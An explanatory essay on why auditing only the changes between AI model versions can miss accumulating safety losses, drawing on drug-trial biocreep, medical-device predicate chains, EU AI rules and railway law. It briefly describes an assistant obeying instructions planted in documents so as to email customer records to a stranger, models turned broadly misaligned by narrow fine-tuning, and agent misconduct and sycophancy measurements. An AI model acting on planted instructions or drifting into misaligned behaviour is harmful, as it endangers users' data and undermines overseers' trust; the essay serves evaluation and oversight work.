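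### Greater abilities, new tools and new users

A disposition can also stay exactly the same and become more dangerous because the model has become more capable. A simple formula separates the two:

expected harm = harmful requests × chance the model complies × chance its help works × damage done

Suppose an old and a new model each receive a million requests for help breaking into computers, and each complies with one in a thousand. The old model's instructions work 1 per cent of the time, which leads to 10 break-ins. The new model is a much better programmer, and its instructions work half of the time, which leads to 500. The diff shows no change in compliance and an improvement in programming, which the developer probably wanted. Neither result looks alarming alone, but the new model causes 50 times as many break-ins.

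MCAS similarly became more dangerous during its development. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, writes in its introductory letter that MCAS evolved from a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one. Boeing had designed it for sharp turns at high speed and later adapted it for low-speed flight. Hart asks whether poor communication was part of the reason nobody dealt with the unintended consequences. The same wrong sensor reading can do more damage when the system acting on it has more control over the aircraft.

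New tools can make an old habit harmful without any change to the weights. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant tends to obey instructions that appear in documents it reads. While it can only summarise leaflets, the worst result is an odd summary. The company then lets it read customers' records and send emails. Someone can now submit a document containing an instruction to email those records to a stranger. Comparing the two versions' weights would show no difference, because the model is the same.

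A correct answer can become wrong when the users change. The assistant tells British customers to call 999 in an emergency. If the company opens branches in France and the assistant gives the same number there, the advice is wrong even though the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed. Rerunning the old test would not reveal the error, because the test lists 999 as the right answer. The test has become obsolete in Rothermel and Harrold's sense, and somebody has to notice that before its result is useful.

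### Whether safe selection works for a neural network

Rothermel and Harrold's method depends on knowing which tests execute changed code. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) points out that this does not carry over directly to a retrained model, because retraining changes no source code and the change in behaviour does not appear in dependency graphs, which show how the parts of a program use one another.

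An auditor could treat the weights as the code, but then every test would run through any updated layer. Even if only one layer changed, safe selection would choose the whole suite, as TestTube did for most versions of the KornShell.

An auditor could still skip a test if they knew the update had changed the token scores for that prompt too little to alter the answer. For example, if the old model's preferred token leads the runner-up by 4 points and no token's score has moved by as much as 2, the same token must still score highest. But the simplest way to find out how far the scores have moved is to run the prompt through the new model, which is most of the work of running the test.

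A company can still choose which tests to rerun when a product has separate parts. If it retrains a model that only reads prescriptions, and the rest of the product never uses that model's output, it can skip the tests of the rest. It has to check that no information passes between the model and the rest of the product, including through people who act on the model's output.

A developer could also copy Facebook and predict which tests are likely to fail. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some encouragement: it used a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterward. But Facebook learned from a large record of previous changes, and a developer releases new models far less often than programmers submit patches. These predictions would also be least reliable for new kinds of failure. Before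 anyone had discovered emergent misalignment, a record of past updates would have given little reason to ask a model trained on insecure code about dictators.

### Small changes inside the model

Defenders of change-only auditing can reply that fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than one would expect from the number of altered weights. If, as Kocher and colleagues hypothesise, fine-tuning mostly reweights existing behaviour, most old approvals should usually remain valid.

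*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) supports part of this reply. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers ranked the attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another, by how much they contributed to a direction associated with misalignment. Three of the top five were in the same places in every model. Restoring the original model's contributions from five heads reduced misaligned answers more than restoring those from randomly chosen heads.

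OpenAI found that ten features out of 2.1 million were enough to control much of the misaligned behaviour. Further fine-tuning on just 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

But a small change inside a model can have wide effects. The toxic persona feature is one direction among millions, and it influences answers about money, politics and health because the model can use the same character in any conversation. The evidence that fine-tuning changes few things therefore helps auditors find the cause of a problem, but it is a much weaker reason to skip tests on unrelated subjects.

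Wang and colleagues found that changes in the most relevant features distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, even when measured on a single prompt. A developer could therefore check these features after every update with very little computation, and investigate if they rise. This would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour whose features researchers have already identified.

### Rerunning the whole suite under new conditions

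After the loss of Ariane 5, the inquiry board recommended testing the complete system before any mission. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* describes a test facility with as much real equipment as technically possible, fed with realistic input data. Engineers would run full simulations there in which the equipment's output affects what it receives next, as it does in flight.

For a language model, this would mean rerunning every test after an update, including those on subjects absent from the training data. The tests should use the new system prompt, tools and permissions. If the assistant can now send emails, the auditor should give it a test mailbox and see what it sends, because what it says it would do may not match what it does. Someone also has to review the expected answers for new users and add tests for new combinations.

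Rerunning automated tests costs much less than inventing them, but a large suite with realistic tools can still be expensive. The rotation that financial auditors use saves money only while conditions stay the same. A developer using a similar schedule could keep to it through minor updates and run the whole suite when the model gains a tool or a new group of users, or becomes markedly more capable.

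The board could name the right test for Ariane 5 because engineers knew its flight path before launch, but a developer often doesn't know what other companies will connect its model to. The pharmacy knows when it gives the assistant access to customers' records, so it has to run those tests itself, even if the developer has not changed the model.

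## How small accepted changes add up across versions

A company that reruns its whole test suite after an update still has to decide how large a drop in score should block the release. If it allows a small drop from the previous version, it relies on the fifth premise, that approvals can be chained.

Some comparisons do chain. If Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, Anna must be taller than Carla. "Not noticeably worse than" doesn't work this way. Let qₖ be version k's true score on a test and δ the loss that reviewers accept per release. Each approval guarantees only that

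qₖ ≥ qₖ₋₁ − δ

and n approvals in a row guarantee only that

qₙ ≥ q₀ − nδ

Suppose the pharmacy's first assistant passes 95 per cent of questions about overdoses to a human, and the company accepts a drop of up to one percentage point per release. If the rate drops by the full point each time, the assistant will pass on only 83 per cent after twelve more releases. The share it answers alone will have more than tripled, from 5 per cent to 17 per cent.

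Losing a point in every release is the worst case. If each release were equally likely to gain or lose a point, the typical net change after twelve releases would be about √12, or 3.5 points, in either direction. Large losses build up only if something repeatedly lowers the score. For example, the pharmacy's customers might dislike waiting for a human, so each round of training on their ratings makes the assistant slightly more likely to answer.

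### What measurement noise does to the chain

Reviewers see test results, which include chance error, not true scores. If the pharmacy asks each version 1,000 questions about overdoses, the standard error of the difference between two versions starts at about one point. Reviewers who block a release only when the drop is statistically significant will miss a true one-point drop more than four times in five. Over twelve releases they would probably see one or two significant drops, but each would look like an isolated bad result.

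A baseline score that is too high or too low by chance also distorts the next comparison. Suppose version 5's true pass rate is 90 per cent, but it happens to score 89. Version 6, whose true rate is 89, will then look unchanged on average. If version 5 had happened to score 91, version 6 would look two points worse on average, and reviewers might block it even though the true rate fell by only one point.

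These errors cancel if somebody adds up the recorded changes. Writing s for a measured score,

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s₁₂ − s₁₁) = s₁₂ − s₀

The company could find the decline in its own records by subtracting the first score from the last. That difference contains the errors of only two measurements, and its standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with a decline of 12.

### Biocreep in drug trials

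Medical researchers face the same problem when an effective treatment already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They often run a non-inferiority trial instead, which tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by less than a chosen margin. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, explain how this works. If C is the old drug's success rate, T the new drug's and M the margin, the researchers have to show that

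C − T < M

The new drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for C − T lies below M. Noise therefore makes it harder for the new drug to pass, whereas it helped the pharmacy's declining assistant. Under this rule, with a margin of one point and 1,000 questions per version, a new assistant would have to score about a point better than the old one to pass.

Narrower margins require larger trials. In an example from D'Agostino and colleagues, where both drugs cure 70 per cent of patients, narrowing the margin from 15 points to 10 raises the number of patients needed from about 400 to about 900.

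A drug can pass this test and still be slightly worse than the old one. If each new drug then becomes the comparator for the next trial, the approved drugs may eventually work no better than a placebo. D'Agostino and colleagues call this biocreep. They consider it a real possibility but easy to address by always using the best available drug as the comparator.

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated chains of 11 trials to find out when bio-creep happens. The first trial in each chain compared a drug with a placebo, and the event that the drug was meant to prevent occurred at 1.5 times the rate in patients on the placebo. The other ten compared new drugs with one that had already passed, and a new drug had to keep at least half of the old drug's advantage over a placebo. They ran 1,000 chains for each combination of conditions and counted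 those that approved an ineffective drug (a placebo-to-drug ratio of event rates of 1.10 or less) or a harmful one (a ratio below 1).

| Conditions | Chains approving an ineffective drug, worst setting | Chains approving a harmful drug, worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| Every drug works equally well in all trials | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
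| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| The share falls, and researchers ignore their uncertainty about the old drug | 48% | 36% |

In many settings in the first row, no chain approved a bad drug. One reason is how the researchers handled uncertainty. They had no direct comparison of a later drug with a placebo, so they added the new drug's estimated advantage over the old one to the old one's estimated advantage over a placebo. The variances add up too:

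variance (new vs placebo) = variance (new vs old) + variance (old vs placebo)

Uncertainty therefore grows with every link in the chain, and later drugs need stronger evidence to pass. The last row of the table shows what happens without this requirement. A change-only audit also lacks it because it treats the previous version's safety as certain.

The results also depended on where the new drugs came from. In most simulations, they came from a pool whose average quality stayed the same, and the standard treatment tended to alternate between getting better and getting worse. When the average new drug was slightly worse than whichever drug was standard at the time, creep could become common. In one setting, the share of chains that approved an ineffective drug rose from zero to 23.3 per cent, even with uncertainty handled correctly. Models resemble this second case when developers build each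 version from the last.

These results also cast doubt on always using the best comparator as a remedy. In the chains where patients changed, the researchers already compared each new drug with the approved drug that had the highest estimated effect. But a drug may have the highest estimate by luck. In one setting the researchers examined closely, the first drug's estimated effect was about a fifth larger in chains where an ineffective drug was later approved than in the others, although its true effect was the same in both groups. When the first drug's effect was overestimated, later drugs could be worse by a larger amount and still be approved.

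Trials can also miss a difference between two drugs because both groups of patients received much the same treatment. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if only 10 per cent of patients switch to the other drug, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent. A comparison of two model versions can likewise miss a difference if many of its prompts could never reveal the behaviour being tested.

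### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed much longer chains for medical devices. Under its 510(k) procedure, the FDA clears a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called its predicate. The predicate may have been cleared the same way.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg, January 2013) examines DePuy's ASR XL, which the FDA cleared in 2008 without a clinical study. The paper traces the implant's predicates, the earlier devices used to justify clearance, back more than five decades through 95 devices. The oldest were three metal hips from before 1976, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). They had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat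 surgery much more often than patients with other implants.

About 13 per cent of ASR XL hip implants in England and Wales needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide in 2010.

Small losses adding up may not be the main explanation. The chain started from poor devices, so the first premise had failed before anyone made a comparison. The ASR XL also combined three characteristics that resembled those of earlier devices, but no earlier device had all three. The researchers call this a split predicate. A model auditor would make the same mistake by accepting a new assistant's web access because one old version had it, and its ability to make payments because another did, when no old version had both.

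According to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, the agency proposed stricter rules the same month the article appeared and finalized them in 2016. Manufacturers had to stop selling total hip replacements of this type until they could show that the device itself was reasonably safe and effective. No total replacement of this type now has that approval, but two related devices that resurface the joint have it.

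The FDA replaced the chain with a full audit for one type of implant, but similar chains remain elsewhere. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* examined 51 hip devices that the agency let onto the market between May 2019 and May 2020. It found that 32 had a direct or indirect link to a predicate that its manufacturer had recalled over its design. Later clearances can therefore still rest on a comparison with a device that failed. The new device doesn't necessarily have the same flaw, since some devices have more than 200 descendants with different designs and materials.

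FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) recommends avoiding predicates with design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems, and choosing ones that perform at least as well as expected. It is a draft and would not be binding even when final. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists it as "under construction".

### Declines across successive models

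In an influential early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports that they found large changes on several tasks. They also found that a version gave a different answer when asked again 2.8 per cent of the time in one case and 7.0 per cent in another. But two versions of each model are too few to show whether changes add up.

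In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on the same questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved by 8 points per generation on average, compared with about 2.2 expected from chance under their assumptions. Of the changes, 47.5 per cent were declines.

Four model lines and five tests give 20 series of three scores. Four series fell at both steps, five rose at both, and the other 11 rose once and fell once. Steady decline was therefore no more common than if each step were equally likely to go up or down. But on a safety test based on toxic and harmless statements, Qwen's score fell from 71.3 to 66.0 and then to 61.7. A reviewer who allowed a drop of six points per generation would have approved both steps and accepted a total loss of 9.6. The models were small, each test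 had only 200 questions, and some generations also differed in model size, so these results are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found similarly mixed results in nine families of models working as agents. The newer model's rate of misconduct was lower in five families and higher in four, with the largest increase, 22.8 percentage points, in Grok. The paper compared each model only with its predecessor, so it can't show how much any family changed over several releases.

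In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy on a scale from 1 (none) to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43, 2.5 Flash 1.71 and 3.0 Flash 1.53. The newest model was less sycophantic than 2.5 Flash but still slightly more sycophantic than 2.0 Flash. A Gemini model assigned the scores, so the small difference between the first and last is less certain than the rise and fall between them.

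There is evidence of stability too. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusals and harmful answers varied less within a family of models than between families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the rate of harmful answers on one test stayed below 0.12 per cent. The paper attributes much of this to developers' safety training, but says its data can't show whether the pattern will continue.

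Losses accumulate much more clearly when people repeatedly fine-tune the same model without renewing its safety training. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained a small Llama model on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn. After each round, they measured a safety score that combined refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, which steers training away from changes that affect safety.

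| | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Any reviewer would notice the losses in the first row. The second row is more relevant to a series of approvals, because no update lost more than 2.7 points. A reviewer who allowed a loss of three points per update would have approved all five updates and accepted a total loss of 9.8 points.

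Drift can also build up without showing in a model's answers. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the copies could reason before answering, their answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. With reasoning switched off, their behaviour worsened steadily as the share rose. These were separate copies rather than successive releases, but the results suggest that several updates could each pass the usual test before the next one caused a sudden change.

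### Testing the remedies on twelve releases

The simplest remedy is to compare many successive releases with the same baseline. After each round of training, Guo and colleagues compared the model's refusal rate with that of the original model and gave the model extra safety training if the rate had fallen by more than 5 per cent of its starting value. The combined safety score still fell by more than 5 per cent, presumably in part because the refusal rate didn't measure truthfulness or bias.

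A company can also set a total allowance for all the releases it plans and divide it among them. Or it can set an absolute threshold, a score that every release must reach regardless of how earlier releases scored. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes something similar for companies that build products on other developers' models, with automatic gates that block updates that fail defined safety and performance standards.

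The table assumes perfect measurement and applies each rule to the pharmacy's assistant, which starts at 95 per cent and would lose a percentage point with every release.

| Rule | Last version approved | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 point below the previous version | 12 | 83% |
| At most 3 points below version 0 | 3 | 92% |
| A total of 3 points, split equally over 12 releases | 0 | 95% |
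| At least 90 per cent | 5 | 90% |

The equal split is the strictest, because it allows a drop of only a quarter of a point per release. It is also the hardest to enforce, because detecting such a small drop would take a very large number of questions. A running account is more practical. The company subtracts each loss from the three points, adds back any gains, and blocks any release that would bring the balance below zero. If the company starts from version 0 and uses the same scores throughout, this gives the same result as the fixed reference.

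Noise affects comparisons with a fixed reference much less than comparisons with the previous version. With 1,000 questions per version, version 4 would have about a 19 per cent chance of going undetected, because its measured loss might be three points or less when the true loss is four. Version 5 would have about a 4 per cent chance and version 6 less than 1. The gap from version 0 keeps growing while the noise stays nearly the same, whereas the drop from the previous version is only one point each time.

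But a mistake in measuring version 0 affects every later decision. If version 0 scores 94 by bad luck, every later version gets an extra point of allowance. The company should therefore test version 0 with many more questions than usual. It can also retest several old versions alongside the new one, so that a change in the judge or the prompts affects them all. Medical researchers do something similar when they look for the shortest effective course of a drug. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids biocreep by testing all the candidate durations in one trial, instead of shortening the course a little in each successive trial.

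The absolute threshold doesn't require comparison with an old model, but it allows a score to fall from 95 per cent to 90 in a single release. Comparing each release with a fixed reference as well would catch that drop. The company should set the threshold by how much harm it can accept, not by the old model's score.

### When a fixed reference goes out of date

A fixed reference can become too lenient. If the assistant improves from 95 per cent to 99 and then falls back to 93, it has lost six points but is still within three points of version 0. The company can prevent this by moving the reference up after a lasting improvement and never moving it down. Before each move, the company should confirm the higher score with a new set of questions. Otherwise it may adopt a version that scored high by chance as the reference, and then block good releases for failing to match it.

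The conditions around the reference can change as well. D'Agostino and colleagues describe a trial that compared clopidogrel with aspirin. Other researchers combined its results with those of 41 older aspirin trials to estimate how clopidogrel would have done against a placebo. Many of the older trials dated from before the 1990s, and medical care had changed so much since then that D'Agostino and colleagues doubted whether aspirin's advantage over a placebo still held. An old model's score is just as hard to interpret if its users asked different questions or it had no access to tools.

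Age alone is a poor guide to when a reference version should be replaced. The FDA considered highlighting medical devices whose predicates, the older devices they were compared against, were more than ten years old, but moved away from the idea after public comments. An old implant may have long-term safety evidence that a new one lacks, while a newer device with software may be better protected against hackers. An AI company could instead review its reference version whenever new tools or users require it to rerun the whole test suite.

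An outside auditor must also check that the reference model hasn't changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used a dated version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's online service. In May 2026 the experiment showed a strong effect in all eight runs. In June the same procedure, with the same version name, showed no effect in any run. The paper concludes that only an unannounced update could plausibly explain the difference, though this is a single case. An auditor who can't store the weights should at least save the reference model's answers and repeat some of the questions before each comparison. If the new answers differ from the saved ones by more than chance explains, the auditor can no longer treat the online model as the same reference.

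## Rules and company reports that judge a model against an earlier one

European rules now give some AI models lighter scrutiny because they resemble earlier models, much as the FDA can clear a new hip implant because it resembles an older one. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

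A developer can show that it meets them by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its signatories. The experts expected the Code's safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

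### Similarly safe or safer models

Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify its systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if it isn't. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control over the model; large cyberattacks; and manipulation on a large scale. For each risk, a signatory can skip some of the work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

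The reference has to meet three conditions.

1. It went on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must also have received the report on it.
2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
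3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition lets a company use a model from June 2025 as the reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code. The third condition excludes models with known problems, but a model can meet this condition simply because nobody has looked hard enough to find its problems.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own.

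1. After identifying the new model's risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, available tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

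The second condition limits the harm from a poor reference model. A model from June 2025 can serve as the reference only for models that are about as weak, and by late 2026 such models are far behind the best. A company's most capable new model will usually fail this condition, so the exemption is mainly useful for smaller, cheaper or specialised models.

The third condition covers new tools, which a comparison of weights would miss, but it covers only *known* differences. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on bad car advice and the model becomes misaligned on other subjects, as OpenAI's copies of GPT-4o did. Its scores for dangerous abilities might not rise, and if nobody has tested the other subjects, the company doesn't know of a difference. The reliability of the exemption therefore depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for differences first.

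The Code also tells companies to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". Suppose each model would get half of all possible questions right, and the company tests both on 200. The standard error of the difference is then five percentage points. A company that dismissed a five-point rise as noise would be resolving the uncertainty in the new model's favour. If it instead required a margin of two standard errors, the new model would have to score ten points *below* the reference. The safety margin supports the second approach, while the allowance for negligible errors and small gains supports the first. The Code gives no number for the margin or the allowance.

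For these comparisons, "model" means a single version, so the company has to decide whether the reference is the version with all its safeguards or one with some of them removed. Almost any new model looks safe compared with a reference that has few safeguards.

### What the company no longer has to do

The exemption mostly removes duties that involve people outside the company.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
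|---|---|---|
| Have independent experts evaluate it before release | Yes, unless the company can't find qualified ones | No, for the risk in question |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release | Yes | No, for the risk in question |
| Send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months | Yes, for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | No, if it qualifies for every risk identified |
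| Publish a summary of the report | Yes, where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks | No |

A company that uses the exemption must still do much more than a change-only audit. Before release, it has to send the AI Office a report justifying its choice of reference model and its claim of similarity. It must also keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission's Code requires evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which can find inherited problems that no comparison would show.

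However, the company is the first to judge that the two models are similar. If it is wrong, the outsiders who might have noticed the mistake have less access to the model and less to read about it. The AI Office can question the justification, but it would rely mainly on the company's own evidence.

The Code justifies the exemption on grounds of proportionality, stating that scrutiny should match the risk and that companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Repeating evaluations takes time. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most of them, which is about half the working time between releases for a company that releases a model every two months. It also includes a provision for companies that can't find qualified outside evaluators, which suggests that the drafters expected a shortage. If evaluators are scarce, it makes sense for them to work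 on the most capable models.

The Code also requires a company to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such grounds include access to additional tools, a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident and a material improvement in evaluation methods. When the company deliberately makes such a change, it must finish reassessing the model before the change goes on the market. These rules address two of the problems with change-only audits, namely unchanged behaviour in new conditions and faults that nobody could test for earlier, but the company decides what counts as material.

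### Whether an exempted model can be the next reference

Suppose model A passes a full assessment, and model B qualifies as similarly safe by comparison with A. The Code doesn't settle whether model C can then qualify by comparison with B.

Under the Code, a reference model released after July 2025 must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". B doesn't seem to meet this requirement, because the Code elsewhere requires a model that loses its exemption to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process, which implies that B left parts of it undone. A company could argue that B did complete the process, since the exemptions are part of it, but this reading seems less natural. Excluding B as a reference is also safer, because the company must then compare C with A, which prevents small increases in risk from adding up along a chain of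 models.

If A later turns out to be unsafe and loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference for B or complete the work it skipped. The company must act sooner if it finds B's own risks unacceptable. If chains are allowed, the Code also leaves open whether C's six months begin when A loses its status or only when B does.

The idea may spread beyond Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests the safety chapter may indicate which practices will shape global expectations. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, included a section on similarly safe or safer models in a template for companies' safety frameworks, though it says the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

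### Companies that modify somebody else's model

The AI Act comes closer to a change-only audit when one company modifies another's model. Recital 109, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, states that the modifier's duties "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning". The European Commission explains that the modifier must document the changes and the new training data, but not the whole model.

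Most modifiers don't even have to do this. In the Commission's interpretation, a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission says it chose this threshold to support innovation, and expects it to spare the vast majority of developers an excessive burden. A small firm that fine-tunes a model to sort its invoices can't reasonably be expected to document how another company built that model.

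The threshold is a poor measure of risk, though. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. If fine-tuning adjusts the same number of weights as pretraining, then

fine-tuning compute ÷ original compute ≈ fine-tuning text ÷ original text

Suppose a model learned from 15 trillion tokens, and a company fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 6 million tokens. The ratio is 0.0000004, about 1/800,000 of the threshold. Yet fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

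Several companies can also modify a model in turn without any of them crossing the limit. If four companies each use 30 per cent of the original training compute, together they use more than the original training did.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use compute to decide which models the AI Act covers, but call it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission chose compute for this purpose because companies can estimate it fairly easily, but may change its approach. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

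A company that changes one of the most advanced models enough to cross the modification threshold must meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, even though its ordinary documentation duties cover only the modification.

The original developer can't use the threshold. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, a model always counts as the same model after its developer works on it further, including by fine-tuning. The developer therefore stays responsible for it throughout its life, however small each update is.

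Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that fine-tuning can give a model different biases and risks. It reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for a model after someone else makes a small modification, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. If this reading is right, the modifier may have no duty to assess the model, and the original provider may not know that anything changed.

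The pharmacy chain would usually be the modifier, so the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would require little of it after a short round of fine-tuning. Other parts of the Act cover finished products and may apply to its assistant.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, sets its threshold for a modified model in words rather than as a fraction. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't define "substantially", so it can cover a small update with large effects, but the developer is the first to judge whether an update qualifies. Whether a model is large enough to count as a frontier model depends on the total compute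 used for its original training and the developer's successive rounds of fine-tuning.

### The railway rule

European railway law has a stricter standard for the baseline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out how a company must assess a significant change to a railway, such as a new signalling system. The company can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, estimating the risk directly, or comparing the changed system with a "reference system".

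A company that chooses comparison may limit its search for hazards to checking that the reference is relevant and identifying where the new system deviates from it. The law therefore allows a change-only audit, but only if the reference first meets four conditions.

- It has proved in use that its safety level is acceptable, and it "would therefore still qualify for approval" in the country where the change will happen.
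- It has similar functions and connections to other systems.
- It works under similar operating conditions.
- It works under similar environmental conditions.

The first condition deals with faults that people once tolerated. An old signalling system may have been acceptable in 1975, but a company can't use it to justify a new one if regulators would reject the old one today. The word "therefore" weakens this a little, because it suggests that a good service record is itself the proof. Even so, a railway company can't rely only on the date the old system entered service, whereas under the AI Code a release date before July 2025 takes the place of a completed assessment.

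The conditions on connections and operation deal with unchanged parts in new surroundings. Ariane 4's inertial reference system had a good record, but under a similar rule it would not have qualified as a reference for Ariane 5, because the new rocket flew a different path.

Where the new system differs from the reference, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe. It can do this using another reference system or one of the other two methods. If it can't, it must add safety measures. An independent assessor then checks how the company applied the process and the results.

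The regulation also addresses the combined effect of small changes. When a company decides whether a change is significant enough for this process, it must consider all recent safety-related changes that it had judged insignificant. It may also skip further analysis of very small risks, but their combined contribution must stay below a defined share of the overall risk.

Applying the railway rule to AI would be difficult. A signalling system can run for decades before anyone uses it as a reference, while a language model may have a successor within two months. Users also keep finding new uses for a language model, so "similar operating conditions" would be hard to establish. A regulator could still adopt the rule's approval requirement and make the reference model pass today's tests before another model is judged against it. Most of those tests are automated, so this would be one of the easier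 improvements to the EU Code.

### When companies start a new assessment

AI companies have also used comparisons with earlier models to decide when a model needs thorough testing. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last model to receive one. Anthropic defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models with every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents.

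Anthropic's choice of baseline made a large difference. Suppose each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. Compared with its immediate predecessor, no release would ever reach the fourfold limit. Compared with the last model that had a comprehensive assessment, the increase is

1.5 → 2.25 → 3.4 → 5.1

so the fourth release triggers a new one. The limit on accumulated fine-tuning had the same effect for updates that used little compute. Neither trigger would reliably catch a small update that changed the model's behaviour sharply, which is why a company also needs cheap tests on every release.

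A company can also compare a model with a trend. METR did this partly when it reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It measured software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimated the task length at which the model succeeds half of the time. The result was about 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, an increase METR considered on trend. METR then extended the trend about six months ahead to judge whether models in that period could pose certain catastrophic risks.

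The second step is essential because being on trend shows only that a model was expected. If the task length started at two hours and doubled every seven months, it would reach 32 hours after 28 months, and every model along the way would be on trend. The trend may eventually reach a dangerous level, so a reviewer has to decide in advance what that level is and check how close the trend has come to it.

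### Safer than the predecessor

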